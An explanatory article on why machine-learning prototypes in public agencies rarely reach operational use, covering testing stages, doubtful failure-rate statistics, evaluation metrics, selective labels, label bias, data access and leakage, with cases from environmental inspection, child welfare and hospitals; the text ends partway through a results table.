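# Why machine-learning prototypes often fail to reach operational use in public agencies, and what has been tried to bridge the gap

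## From research prototype to daily use

Public agencies make the same kinds of decision thousands of times a year, and they rarely have the staff to look closely at every case. A food-safety authority picks which kitchens to inspect this week, a child-protection office decides which family a social worker visits first, and a weather service decides whether a line of storms warrants a warning. Machine learning, in which a computer derives rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, looks well suited to these decisions because agencies keep long records of past cases and their outcomes. Researchers have built many models for this purpose, but officials never get to use many of them.

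### How a model produces a risk score

Take kitchen inspections. The researcher starts with a table that has one row for each past inspection. Most of the columns hold what the agency knew before the visit, such as the number of earlier violations and the years since the last inspection. The final column holds what the inspector found. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula that turns the earlier columns into a good guess at the final one. In logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest methods, the formula is

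score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·x + c·y))

where x is the number of earlier violations and y the number of years since the last visit. The algorithm picks a, b and c so that the outcomes in the records come out as probable as possible. Suppose it settles on −3, 0.8 and 0.5. A kitchen with two earlier violations and no visit for two years then scores 0.40, and a kitchen with a clean record and a visit one year ago scores 0.08. These are *risk scores*: numbers that rank cases by how likely a stated event is. If the model is well calibrated, inspectors would find a violation in about 40 of every 100 kitchens that score 0.40. Newer methods replace the short formula with hundreds of decision trees or many layers of arithmetic, which are harder to read, but the table that goes in and the score that comes out are of the same kind.

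Agencies mostly treat the score as advice about where to look. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's inventory of government AI, reports that the Dutch agency CIBG uses a model to pick out applications for re-registration as a health professional that are more likely to fall short of the legal requirements. The *decision-maker*, meaning the official who acts on the prediction, may work down the ranked list from the top or depart from it, so even an accurate score may not change what the official does. A food inspector, for example, may pass over the first kitchen on the list because she knows that it changed hands last month.

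### The stages and what each one proves

A *research prototype* is a model that researchers have built and tested on past data but that no official yet relies on. Its first serious test is a *backtest*, in which the researcher trains the model on, say, kitchen inspection records up to the end of 2022 and then uses it to rank the cases of 2023. This takes little effort, and if the violations cluster near the top of the list, the records contain a usable pattern that lasted at least a year. But the agency knows the outcome only for the cases it chose to examine, a problem that researchers call *selective labels*, so a backtest cannot show what inspectors would have found in the kitchens they never visited. A backtest also makes the model look better than it would in daily use, because the researcher works from complete records, whereas some complaints may not yet have been entered when the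 agency has to make a real decision.

*Shadow running* tests the model on untidy data by running it on the agency's live records before its predictions influence any decision. The team stores the predictions and later compares them with what happened. This shows whether the data arrive in time and whether the model is as accurate on current cases as it was in the backtest. It does not show how staff would use the scores, since no decision-maker has acted on one.

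An agency needs a *pilot* to learn how staff use a prototype in their daily work. A pilot is a time-limited trial in which, typically, one office or a few teams get the tool for some months. It shows whether people open the tool, whether it fits the order in which they do their work, and what they do when they disagree with it. It often cannot show whether the tool improves the work, because the offices that volunteer tend to be the enthusiastic ones, the developers are on hand to fix problems, and without a comparison group nobody knows how those months would have gone without the tool.

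In a *field test*, inspectors carry out the model's choices and the agency compares the results with those of its own choices, ideally with cases assigned to the two methods at random. Some inspectors visit kitchens that the old method would have passed over, so the test also provides some of the outcomes that are missing from a backtest because of selective labels. It gives the best evidence available that the model chooses better than the agency does, but that evidence becomes outdated as businesses adapt, record-keeping changes, and the researchers leave.

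*Operational use* is routine use in an agency's real decisions, with someone responsible for keeping the tool running. It is easy to forget to assign that responsibility. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Chris Chapo, who ran data and analytics at the clothing retailer Gap, told an industry panel about an early model for working out which sizes to stock. An engineer recoded it and put it into service. Four years later, the company noticed that the model had been broken for three and a half years, which Chapo blamed on nobody owning it.

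Agencies do not always take these steps in order, and a pilot may include a field test. Official statistics also use broader categories. US federal agencies report their uses of AI to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines pre-deployment as the development or acquisition stage, which covers both a model that has just finished its backtest and one that has run in shadow for a year. A use counts as operational once it is "actively authorized or utilized", so an approved tool that few people use gets the same label as one that guides decisions every day. OMB leaves out basic and applied research unless it is aimed at a particular agency application, already influences decisions about individuals, or has an approved agreement for transfer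 into operations. A model that a university team builds with no agency waiting to use it will therefore normally not appear in the reports.

### How often tools stall

Agencies sometimes drop AI tools that they have publicly praised. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes. One was Aigent, which summarised evidence for decision letters about a disability benefit. Another was A-cubed, which was to give jobcentre staff quick access to advice on helping people towards work. The department's annual report had praised both, and in November 2024 the department held them up as examples of what AI could do for its staff. Both were generative tools, meaning software that composes text, and the department had piloted them itself, so they had the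 agency backing that many research prototypes lack. A third tool, Whitemail, which scans incoming letters for signs of a vulnerable claimant, stayed in use. A government spokesperson replied that proof-of-concept projects are "deliberately short" and that not all of them should become long-term. That may well be right, but the spokesperson did not say whether the dropped prototypes had failed a test or had lost their funding or their sponsor.

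Wider surveys point the same way, though less clearly than their headline findings suggest. The OECD (2025) analysed 200 uses of AI across 11 areas of government and concluded that many initiatives remain in the pilot phase. The chapter behind that conclusion, *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, draws on several collections of cases whose results differ a good deal. In a European Commission database of nearly 1,500 cases, 58% were still in planning, development or pilot. In the OECD's own sample, most had moved past small pilots, though usually not beyond the office or process where they began. The OECD says its sample favours more advanced projects because finished ones leave more public information behind. The same bias probably explains why 70% of cases are implemented in a Latin American database that researchers assembled from public sources.

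The OECD still thinks that more projects should have reached implementation by now. It argues that most governments are using long-established methods, so the novelty of the technology cannot explain why there are so many pilots. A UK parliamentary committee also found few examples of adoption at scale in British government. The OECD admits, however, that agencies may no longer report older tools as AI because the tools have become so ordinary. The OECD's more recent *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) plausibly links weak measurement to "a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale". Of 36 member countries, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only 10 reported measuring the impact of any of it. An agency that has not measured its pilot has little basis for deciding whether to expand or close it.

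American figures look similar. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that most uses in fiscal 2022 were in planning and only about 200 were in current use.

These shares don't measure how often projects fail. The federal inventory had five times as many entries in 2025 as in 2023, and a list growing that fast will include many early-stage projects even if all of them eventually succeed. The count of retired uses, which FedScoop puts at roughly 9% of the 2025 list, doesn't measure failure over time either, because OMB lets agencies delete a retired use after reporting it once. The Brookings analysis also found that in-house and contracted development are about evenly split among projects not yet deployed,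 while contractors worked on 72% of fully deployed ones. Agencies may be developing more of their newer projects in-house, or they may be able to build prototypes that they cannot put into service alone. The inventory data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The claim that 85 to 90% never reach production

Talks and trade articles give a much starker figure, that 85 to 90% of machine-learning projects never reach "production", the industry's word for operational use. The figure has several origins, none of which is an actual count of projects.

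The 87% version goes back to the panel at which Chapo spoke. In its write-up, VentureBeat asked why only 13% of data science projects make it into production, but gave no source for the figure. The 85% version has two sources, both from Gartner, a market-research firm. According to TechTarget's *How to increase the success rate of data science projects*, Gartner estimated in 2016 that 60% of big-data projects fail, and a year later one of its analysts said the real number was around 85%. Separately, Gartner (2018) predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. A project generally has to be running before it can deliver wrong results, but Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* describes how numerous articles turned the prediction into a statement that 85% of projects fail to deliver.

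The same firm got a far less pessimistic result when it surveyed companies. Gartner (2022) reported that on average 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production, compared with 53% in its 2019 survey. The newer figure comes from 699 respondents in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom, all at organisations that had deployed AI or meant to within three years. It excludes projects that ended before the pilot stage, so a rate measured from the first prototype would be lower.

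Two related claims also have weak support. Writers usually credit the research institute RAND with the claim that 80% of AI projects fail, and the OECD chapter repeats it as an estimate. But RAND interviewed 65 experts about the causes of failure and took the 80% figure from other research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* makes clear. The newer claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail is based on 52 interviews and a survey of 153 people, as the podcast host Wiblin pointed out.

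No public-sector count supports a failure rate of 85 or 90%. The closest is the Dutch inventory, for which the Algemene Rekenkamer asked 70 government organisations to list every AI system they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years. Of the 433 systems they listed, 120 were in use, 20 were no longer in use, 121 were experiments that had ended, 167 were ongoing experiments, and five had an unknown status. Excluding the ongoing experiments and the unknowns leaves 261 systems, of which 121, or 46%, ended before reaching operational use. Even if all 167 ongoing experiments failed, the share would rise only to 67%.

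The Dutch number also has weaknesses. The organisations reported on themselves, and the auditors did not check the answers. An abandoned experiment is easier to forget than software that runs every day, which would make the true rate of stalling higher. The list also mixes risk models with antivirus programs and transcription software, and 29% of the systems in use or under trial came ready-made from an outside supplier. Most importantly, the list covers only systems that agencies know about. None of these sources includes a count of prototypes that appear only in a university's publications, so the rate for those could be above 90% or well below it.

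### Why some tools ought to stop

Each stage of testing tends to take more resources than the one before. A backtest takes an analyst's time, while a field test takes inspectors away from visits they would otherwise have made. Agencies should therefore start with many prototypes and drop the weak ones early. Some should fail, because tests that every prototype passes do little to separate the good from the weak. The OECD calls failures in early experiments "inevitable" and advises governments to fail quickly. Some of the Dutch officials whom the Algemene Rekenkamer interviewed similarly said that an agency still learns from a disappointing experiment. Putting a system into service without adequate checks can do more damage than a failed experiment. Nesta's *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, which the British innovation foundation wrote in response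 to the dropped DWP prototypes, cites a Home Office visa algorithm and the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, both of which went into service without proper checks on their limits.

One therefore has to know why a project stopped before concluding that anybody did something wrong. Some of the Dutch experiments ended for good reasons, because the model predicted too poorly or the legal department advised against it. Yet the organisations said that 82 of the 141 discontinued systems had performed as well as expected or better, and that only about a quarter had done worse. Some ended because nobody had the capacity to develop them further. For 42 of the 120 systems still in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

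## What the model predicts and how its success is measured

Whether a model does well depends on what its developers train it to predict and how they score its predictions. Researchers usually choose a score that lets them compare algorithms. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors needs to know how many of the visits its inspectors can make would turn up a real problem. These two measures can differ so much that a model with an excellent published score would not help the agency.

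### Accuracy and precision at capacity

Suppose an environmental agency oversees 10,000 facilities, 1,000 of them are breaking the rules, and the agency has enough inspectors for 200 visits a year. The most familiar measure of a model is *accuracy*, the share of all its predictions that turn out right:

accuracy = (violators predicted to violate + compliant facilities predicted to comply) / all facilities

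If 1,000 of 10,000 facilities are violators, a model that predicts "no violation" for every facility is 90% accurate but finds no violators. Flagging 200 facilities at random would find about 20 violators, yet its accuracy would be only 88.4%, because the 180 compliant facilities it flags count as errors. A good model that flags 200 facilities, 120 of them violators, is 90.4% accurate. That is only 0.4 percentage points better than the model that finds none, because both models are correct about the thousands of compliant facilities that neither flags.

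*Precision at capacity* looks only at the cases that the agency has the resources to act on:

precision at capacity = true cases among the k top-ranked cases / k

Here k is 200. The good model finds violations at 120 of its top 200 facilities, or 60%, compared with 10% for random selection. The model that predicts "no violation" everywhere gives every facility the same score, so its top 200 would be no better than a random selection.

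Researchers also report *recall*, the share of all true cases that the model finds. The good model finds 120 of the 1,000 violators, a recall of 12%. Most of the shortfall comes from the limited number of inspectors, since even a perfect list of 200 would miss 800 violators.

### How a better score can give a worse list

Many papers rank models by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen violator a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant facility, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC covers the whole list, a model can have a high AUC because it sorts the middle and bottom well, even though inspectors will never visit those facilities.

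Imagine two models for the same 10,000 facilities. Model A puts 900 of the 1,000 violators into a high-risk group of 3,000, but orders the facilities within each group no better than chance. Model B recognises one conspicuous type of violator and orders everything else at random, so that its top 200 contain 140 violators. For model A, a violator lands in the high-risk group with probability 0.9 and a compliant facility with probability 2,100/9,000, or about 0.23. This gives

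AUC = 0.9 × 0.77 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1 × 0.77) ≈ 0.83

The same calculation gives model B only 0.57.

| | AUC | Violators found in 200 visits | Precision at capacity | Violators found in 3,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 20 | 10% | 300 |
| Model A | 0.83 | 60 | 30% | 900 |
| Model B | 0.57 | 140 | 70% | about 386 |

Model A has the higher AUC, but the agency would find 80 fewer violators a year with it than with the other model. If the agency could make 3,000 visits, model A would be far better. Researchers therefore need to know how many visits the agency can make before they can tell which model suits it, and that number may change with the next budget.

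### Why a backtest may not hold for uninspected sites

The outcome is known at all 10,000 of the invented agency's facilities, but a real agency learns the outcome only where it sends an inspector. This problem, called selective labels, does more damage than a shortage of data alone would.

Suppose an agency has 5,000 facilities with clean records, which inspectors normally leave alone. Last year they visited 100 of them because neighbours had phoned about a smell, and they found violations at 40. Nobody entered the calls in the database. A researcher now trains a model on the inspection records, and it predicts a violation rate of about 40% for facilities with clean records. The model passes a backtest on inspections she held back, because the clean-record facilities among those also violate about 40% of the time. But the true rate may be 2% among the 4,900 facilities that nobody phoned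 about. When the agency runs the model on its full register, thousands of these facilities get a high score, and inspectors spend the year visiting facilities that mostly have no violations.

The neighbours' calls had determined which clean-record sites entered both the training and test data, so no backtest on those records could have caught the error. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same mechanism in models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors may order a confirming test for reasons that the trace doesn't show. A trace without any sign of disease can then be associated with higher risk among the patients they test, even though it isn't among those they don't. Medical statisticians have long called this problem verification bias.

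Bail decisions are the standard example of selective labels in machine learning. As *The Selective Labels Problem* pointed out in 2017, a judge must release a defendant to learn whether he would return for trial. She may also notice things in the courtroom that are never recorded in the file. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in child welfare, policing, urban planning and financial auditing, so the problem affects much of what public agencies would like to predict.

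Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to inspected sites that resemble many uninspected ones. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of sites and the outcome, and if every kind of site had some chance of being inspected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both assumptions to produce a single estimate. When the decision-maker had information that the algorithm lacked, it can provide only a range, and only for some measures of error. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argued that the standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete, because if inspectors never visit a certain kind of site, there are no inspected examples to give extra weight to.

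The range can be too wide to help. Suppose inspectors happened to visit 50 of the model's top 200 facilities last year and found violations at 30 of them. Precision at capacity was 15% if the other 150 were all compliant and 90% if they were all in violation. Statisticians are working on sharper methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a new set by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated it on a criminal-justice case.

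An agency can also collect the missing outcomes itself by sending inspectors to a few randomly chosen sites. If the invented agency chose 20 of its 200 visits at random, it would find about two violators on those 20, whereas it might have found up to twelve by using the good model to choose them. Twenty visits are too few for a reliable estimate, so the agency would have to keep making random visits, and finding fewer violators, for several years.

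### A sevenfold gain that shrank to a doubling

An early study of American water pollution shows how much a simulated gain can depend on the simulation's rules. *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (Jordan, 2018) describes the study, by graduate students Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks. Under the Clean Water Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities but can inspect fewer than a tenth of them in a year. The students trained models on past inspections to predict whether a facility would fail an inspection, using its location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those not yet inspected.

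Next they simulated four ways of allocating inspections. With the fewest constraints, visits went to the facilities with the highest scores, and the expected number of violations found was about seven times the current number. That fell to about double the current number when the students guaranteed every facility some chance of an inspection and accounted for differences between the states' inspection budgets. Both constraints make sense, because operators who know that nobody will visit may let their standards slip, and one state's inspectors can't be sent to another.

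The doubling is therefore the figure to quote, but it is still a forecast. Hino, Benami and Brooks calculated the expected violations from the model's own risk scores, and no one inspected the sites to check. Selective labels can make scores too high at sites that inspectors have never visited. If that happened here, both estimated gains are too high as well. Finding out would take a field test, such as the one on American hazardous-waste inspections. The students also warned that operators could alter the data they report about themselves once they learned what raised a score. Their remedies, according to Jordan, include some random inspections and regular retraining.

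### The recorded outcome and the one the agency cares about

Even with a full set of inspections, the model would learn only from what inspectors recorded. A food-safety authority wants to prevent illness, but its records list violations, and the number recorded depends partly on the inspector. Researchers call a systematic difference between recorded and true outcomes *label bias*.

Adding more columns of data can make a model worse if its label is biased. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should give the algorithm all the data they have, on the grounds that useless columns do no harm. But suppose the inspector in the northern district writes up every cracked tile. If the developer adds a column for the district, the model gets better at predicting recorded violations, and the agency sends more inspectors north,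 where the kitchens are no dirtier than elsewhere. A backtest would count this as an improvement because it uses the same records.

The EPA's water programme aimed to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance", its category for the most serious violations, between 2018 and 2022, and the agency had asked university laboratories to help with machine learning. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, tested what a model built for that target would do. Broadly, a facility enters the category for its discharges if, within two quarters, it exceeds a limit four times by any amount or twice by a wide margin (40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen, 20% for toxic ones). Exceeding the limit by more than that makes no difference to the classification. Yet among nitrogen violators with individual permits,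 the half with the smallest excesses accounted for only 1.8% of the total excess, while a single permit accounted for 40%.

Benami and colleagues trained two random forests, which are models that average the results of many decision trees, on the same 27 inputs. One predicted whether a facility would be in serious violation. The other predicted how far the facility would exceed its limits, using the sum

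E = Σ pᵢ/40 + Σ pⱼ/20

where each pᵢ is the percentage by which a conventional pollutant exceeds its limit and each pⱼ is the same for a toxic one. They then took the same number of facilities from the top of each list and checked them against the reports for late 2019. Of the facilities that the yes-or-no model chose, 97% were in serious violation, with an average excess of 116 on this scale. For the model that predicted amounts, the figures were 87% and 210. The two lists had only about half their facilities in common.

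The yes-or-no model had an AUC of 0.93, which is excellent by the usual standard. It was the right choice for an agency that wanted to lower its rate of violations, but the model that predicted amounts would probably have been better for one that wanted cleaner rivers. Even the sum is only a proxy for harm, because it adds up percentages. A plant that discharges 150 units against a limit of 100 counts the same as one that discharges 1,500 against a limit of 1,000, whatever the pollutant does to the river. The choice of model also affected which communities got attention. The model that predicted amounts selected facilities in more densely populated areas, where minority residents made up 19% of the population on average, compared with 16.7% for the yes-or-no model.

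### Which facilities count

Before anyone trained a model, the EPA had also limited its initiative to facilities with individual permits, which a regulator writes for one site. This left out about 37,800 facilities with general permits, which set common terms for many similar dischargers. Which kind a plant holds depends largely on the state. In 2018, 42% of sewage treatment plants had general permits and were therefore excluded, even though their discharge limits were broadly similar to those of covered plants. Benami and colleagues found that the excluded facilities tended to be in more densely populated areas, with more minority residents, than the average covered facility, so the exclusion shifted attention away from those areas.

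The agency had a practical reason, since states did not yet have to send it electronic reports for general permits. About 30% of both general and individual permits are in serious violation when failures to report count as violations, as they do under the Act. For discharges alone, the rates are 3% for general permits and 10.5% for individual permits, but these figures come from reports that operators file themselves, and the difference arose largely because many holders of general permits had filed nothing. A model that counted missing reports as evidence of clean water would direct inspectors away from operators who don't file.

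All these figures describe the programme in 2018 and 2019, but the problem is general. Precision at capacity measures only the facilities on the list, so a model can score 97% even if its data omit a sewage works across the state line.

### Predicting which children's cases will escalate

In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a British research organisation, published a test of machine learning with four English local authorities. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) summarises the design. Practitioners in each authority picked two outcomes, eight in all. The models predicted whether a case would escalate after a point at which a social worker has to decide whether to step in. One outcome, for instance, was whether a child whose case the council had closed without action would return within 12 months and then go on a child protection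 plan or into care. The models learned from three to seven years of records. Some versions also used the text of social workers' reports, and some learned only from earlier cases, as a model in daily use would have to.

The researchers fixed their standard in advance. They used *average precision*, which one gets by going down the ranked list, noting the precision each time a true case appears, and averaging the results:

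average precision = (1/P) × Σ (precision at the rank of each true case)

where P is the number of true cases. A random order scores about the same as the share of true cases, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes. To count as a success, a model had to score above 0.65, a bar that the researchers considered too low for actual use. None of the 24 models cleared it. Ten of them did have an AUC above 0.65, but Clayton and colleagues call this an "easy win", because it came from recognising the many children who were not at risk.

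On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. If 50 of 1,000 cases were going to escalate, a model with these averages would flag 25 children, be right about 10 of them and miss 40 others. Its accuracy would be 94.5%, slightly below the 95% achieved by flagging nobody.

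Low recall is more serious here than in the inspection example. The invented environmental agency misses most violators because it can make only 200 visits, whereas a council has to decide about every child referred to it. Clayton and colleagues worried that low scores would discourage social workers from following up valid concerns. They also advised councils to ask whether such predictions are any better than guessing. The error rates suggest that these were, since 10 of the 25 warnings in the example were correct, eight times as many as chance would give. That might be accurate enough for choosing which families to offer early voluntary help, where a wrong guess does less harm. But only 26% of the 129 social workers polled in the study supported using predictions to help practitioners identify families for early help, and that was the most popular use in the poll.

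Like many official records, the outcomes have the weakness that they show only what the council did about a child. Removal into foster care, which some American tools predict, has the same weakness. A child whose abuse nobody noticed counts as a case that did not escalate, and so does a child whom a social worker kept safe by stepping in early.

Adding more cases might have improved just over half of the models, but adding older records probably would not have. Using the written reports made some models better and others worse. Michael Sanders, who ran What Works and co-wrote the study, told Community Care that text is especially likely to go out of date as staff and ways of working change. Methods for analysing text have improved greatly since 2020, so the mixed result from the written reports may no longer hold. The study did not try to establish whether machine learning could ever work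 in children's services, and Sanders invited anyone with a better model to publish its results.

### Wildfire models and what fire services need

Wildfires are even rarer when counted by square kilometre and day, and researchers often deal with this by discarding most of the days without fire, sometimes keeping only one for each fire. Suppose a model catches 90% of fires and raises a false alarm on 10% of fire-free days. In a test with equal numbers of fires and fire-free days, 90% of its alarms are right. If there is actually one fire for every 999 fire-free days, the same model raises about 111 false alarms for each fire it catches, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are right. Results in actual use may be even worse, because a random selection of fire-free days includes lakes and wet January mornings, which any model can tell apart from a dry forest in August.

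How early a model detects a fire matters as much as how many false alarms it raises. Many of the image collections that researchers use to train fire-detecting cameras show either undisturbed forest or a large fire. A model can sort these pictures almost perfectly and still be useless for early warning, because somebody has usually reported a fire by the time it is that large. Crews need to hear about the first thin smoke, but models that look for smoke raise many false alarms, and staff soon stop trusting them.

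Forecasts have to match the area and time period that a fire service plans for. A prediction that a fire will start somewhere in California this summer is almost certain to be right, but it is too broad for a fire chief to act on. A forecast for each square kilometre tomorrow also has limited use, because chance determines much of what happens at that scale and the resulting map tends to mark places that experienced crews already know. French fire services are organised by *département*, an area roughly the size of a county, and do much of their planning day to day, so they need to know how bad tomorrow will be across the whole area. The usual scores suit this task badly because they penalise calling an extreme day "high" as much as calling it "low", although only the second mistake would leave a service badly short of crews.

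Services also differ in which errors they can tolerate. Constant alerts wear people out, so a service that sees many fires may prefer to miss a few small ones, while a service that sees few, and whose crews are less prepared for them, may accept more false alarms. In the French *département* of Doubs, the fire service and a university laboratory designed a tool called PredictOps to inform staffing decisions. It forecasts the demand for emergency crews over the next few hours, for fires and all other emergencies, and the service has used it since 2021.

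## Assembling agency data and keeping it flowing

A researcher can publish a backtest using a single data file, but a fire service that wants a forecast for the next few hours needs fresh data around the clock. Much of the work of turning a research prototype into a working tool is preparing data and keeping it current. Somebody has to get access to the agency's records, link them across systems, define the *label* (the outcome that the model learns to predict), clean the data, build a feed that delivers new records on time, and watch for *drift* (change in the data over time). Most of these steps can go wrong without producing an error message.

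### Getting access

Brasil Participativo is the Brazilian government's website for collecting policy proposals from citizens. In January 2025, a team of data scientists began work on a model to sort the proposals by theme. In Ferreira and Rocha's *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), a project member said that it took six to eight months to first get into the database, and that later requests usually took two to three months. Although the software was stable throughout, the project had to wait for approvals from the government staff who ran the infrastructure and for expired credentials to be renewed. Meanwhile, the data scientists worked mostly from an exported file.

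Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, sort such obstacles into 13 types, which they drew from 43 earlier studies and revised after comments from 21 experts. Five are technological, such as inconsistent records, missing documentation and outdated computers. Four are organisational, such as unclear responsibilities and staff who know little about data. The other four come from the agency's environment, including agencies' reluctance to share data with each other, which the researchers group with legal barriers such as limits on reusing personal data.

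The kind of obstacle determines who can remove it. A faster server would not have shortened the wait in Brazil, and no single agency can make another share its data. The sorting is rough, though. Nikiforova and colleagues list fragmented data ownership as a technological problem, but engineers can't decide who owns a database. Their list also shows only which obstacles the literature mentions, not how many projects each has stopped.

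### Linking, labelling and cleaning

Suppose a food-safety authority identifies kitchens by licence number, its complaints line records street addresses, and the tax office uses company numbers. Linking these records requires a rule for deciding which ones belong to the same kitchen. If the rule is too loose, it can merge two restaurants in the same building. A rule that is too strict can fail to link a kitchen to its three complaints, so that it looks the same in the linked table as one that nobody complained about. Businesses that often change their name or address are the hardest to link, so these mistakes will tend to make their records look better than they should.

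Even perfectly linked databases can't supply records that don't exist. Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions*, point out that child-protection agencies know least about a child when somebody first phones the hotline, yet must decide early whether to investigate the family and whether to remove the child. Agencies can't undo those decisions by the time they have fuller records.

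Defining the label means turning a vague concern into a rule that a computer can apply to old records. A Danish research team did this for a tool called Decision Support, which two municipalities piloted on 208 child-protection cases between November 2018 and February 2019. Moreau Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), in *Failing Our Youngest*, audited the tool after obtaining its formula, but not its data, through a freedom-of-information request. The developers had taken about 120,000 notifications of concern from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the authorities placed the child outside the home, received a severe notification or started a preventive measure. Preventive measures in Danish law range from foster care to practical help for the family or a place in a youth club. The auditors could not find out whether the developers had used all of them. If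 they did, the model learned to treat a child sent to a youth club as the same kind of case as a child taken from home.

A label also needs a date on which the agency makes its prediction. In an example from Chor and colleagues, an agency wants to plan a child's placement within 30 days of removal from home and gives caseworkers a prediction on day 20. The researcher should then train the model on children who had been away from home for 20 days, using only what the agency knew by that day.

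Cleaning depends on knowing what the entries mean. A blank in the column for violations may mean that the inspector found none, that she didn't check, or that a clerk hasn't typed up the form. An agency with a data dictionary, which explains every field, can answer this quickly. Brasil Participativo had no such catalogue. Ferreira and Rocha found the rules for calculating its figures scattered across the team's code, so people had to reconstruct them whenever two results disagreed.

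### How the answer gets into a backtest

*Leakage* occurs when a model uses information in testing that it would not have when making a real prediction. Agency databases are prone to it because staff keep editing them. Suppose an inspector finds a violation in a kitchen on 12 March 2023, and a researcher receives a copy of the database the following January. The copy may include edits made after the inspection, which a model predicting the violation beforehand would not have had.

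| Field | In the database on the morning of the visit | In the researcher's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints in the 90 days before the visit | 0 | 1 (received 8 March, entered 15 March) |
| Risk class | Medium | High (a clerk changed it after the visit) |
| Date of repeat visit | Blank | 9 April 2023 |

The first row is a late entry, the second is an overwritten field, and the third is information that exists only because the kitchen failed. All three make the kitchen look easier to identify than it was.

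The overwritten field alone can make a model look much better in a backtest than it would be in daily use. Suppose inspectors visited 1,000 kitchens that year and found violations at 100. On the mornings of the visits, 200 kitchens were in the high class, and 40 of those had violations. The clerk later moved the other 60 violators into the high class, so in the January copy it contains 260 kitchens, including all 100 violators. A model that flags the high class would have a precision of 38% in the backtest and miss no violators, but in daily use its precision would be 20% and it would miss 60 of the 100.

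The repeat-visit column would produce a perfect backtest, which would at least look suspicious. *Bioleak* gives a medical equivalent, a billing code that a hospital enters because of a diagnosis.

*bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding such errors, calls this target leakage. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) detected it because its first models predicted implausibly well which engineering students would drop out. Two of the data columns were administrative entries that the university had made after the outcome. Late complaints and altered risk classes are harder to notice, since they may only turn a mediocre result into a good one.

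Published research contains many such errors. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in their own field. The errors affected 329 studies in total, and all 20 papers reported leakage. Because the search was for papers that reported errors, these counts don't show how common leakage is. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) compared models with and without leakage and found that leakage inflated the AUC, with striking differences in 2009, when an unexpected shock hit. A backtest with leakage may therefore mislead an agency most about the events that are hardest to foresee.

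The Danish developers rescaled every variable using its average and spread across all the notifications before they set aside 30% for testing. Moreau Hansen and colleagues rightly call this leakage, because the test cases influenced the training data. But with 120,000 notifications, the choice of test cases hardly changes the averages, so the effect was probably small. The random split may have done more harm, because several notifications can concern the same child, and a test is easier when it includes children who also appear in the training data.

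The standard remedy is to rebuild each table as it stood on the day of the prediction. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings* (2026), which predicts students' results from online-course logs, requires the researcher to delete everything after the cut-off date from every source before linking and summarising the data. The software records the latest date used for each group of inputs and stops if that date falls after the cut-off. Such checks take little computing because they don't require training a model, as *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) points out.

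These checks need the right date. The complaint in the table would pass a check based on when the authority received it but fail one based on when somebody entered it. If the database kept only the kitchen's new risk class, no check can recover the old one, so the agency has to start saving dated copies. Economists already do this for official statistics. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026) cites their finding that forecast errors can look too small when researchers test on revised figures instead of those first published.

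Dated copies are not enough when a large language model makes the predictions. If the event happened before the model's training cutoff, the model may recall the reported outcome instead of predicting it, according to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026). A clean test needs cases whose outcomes came after the cutoff.

### From a research extract to a live feed

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. The researchers had trained it on a research database that receives records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too late for a daily prediction, so they built a second pipeline with a delay of under eight hours. They also had to take the list of patients from a different table, because the codes that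 mark someone as an inpatient can change during the stay.

The team ran the model in shadow mode from July 2020 to June 2021, on 26,864 hospital stays. They then ran the same model on data for the same period from the research database, so any difference between the two results had to come from the pipeline.

| Source of the data | Period | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Research database | 2019–20 | 0.778 |
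| Research database | 2020–21 | 0.783 |
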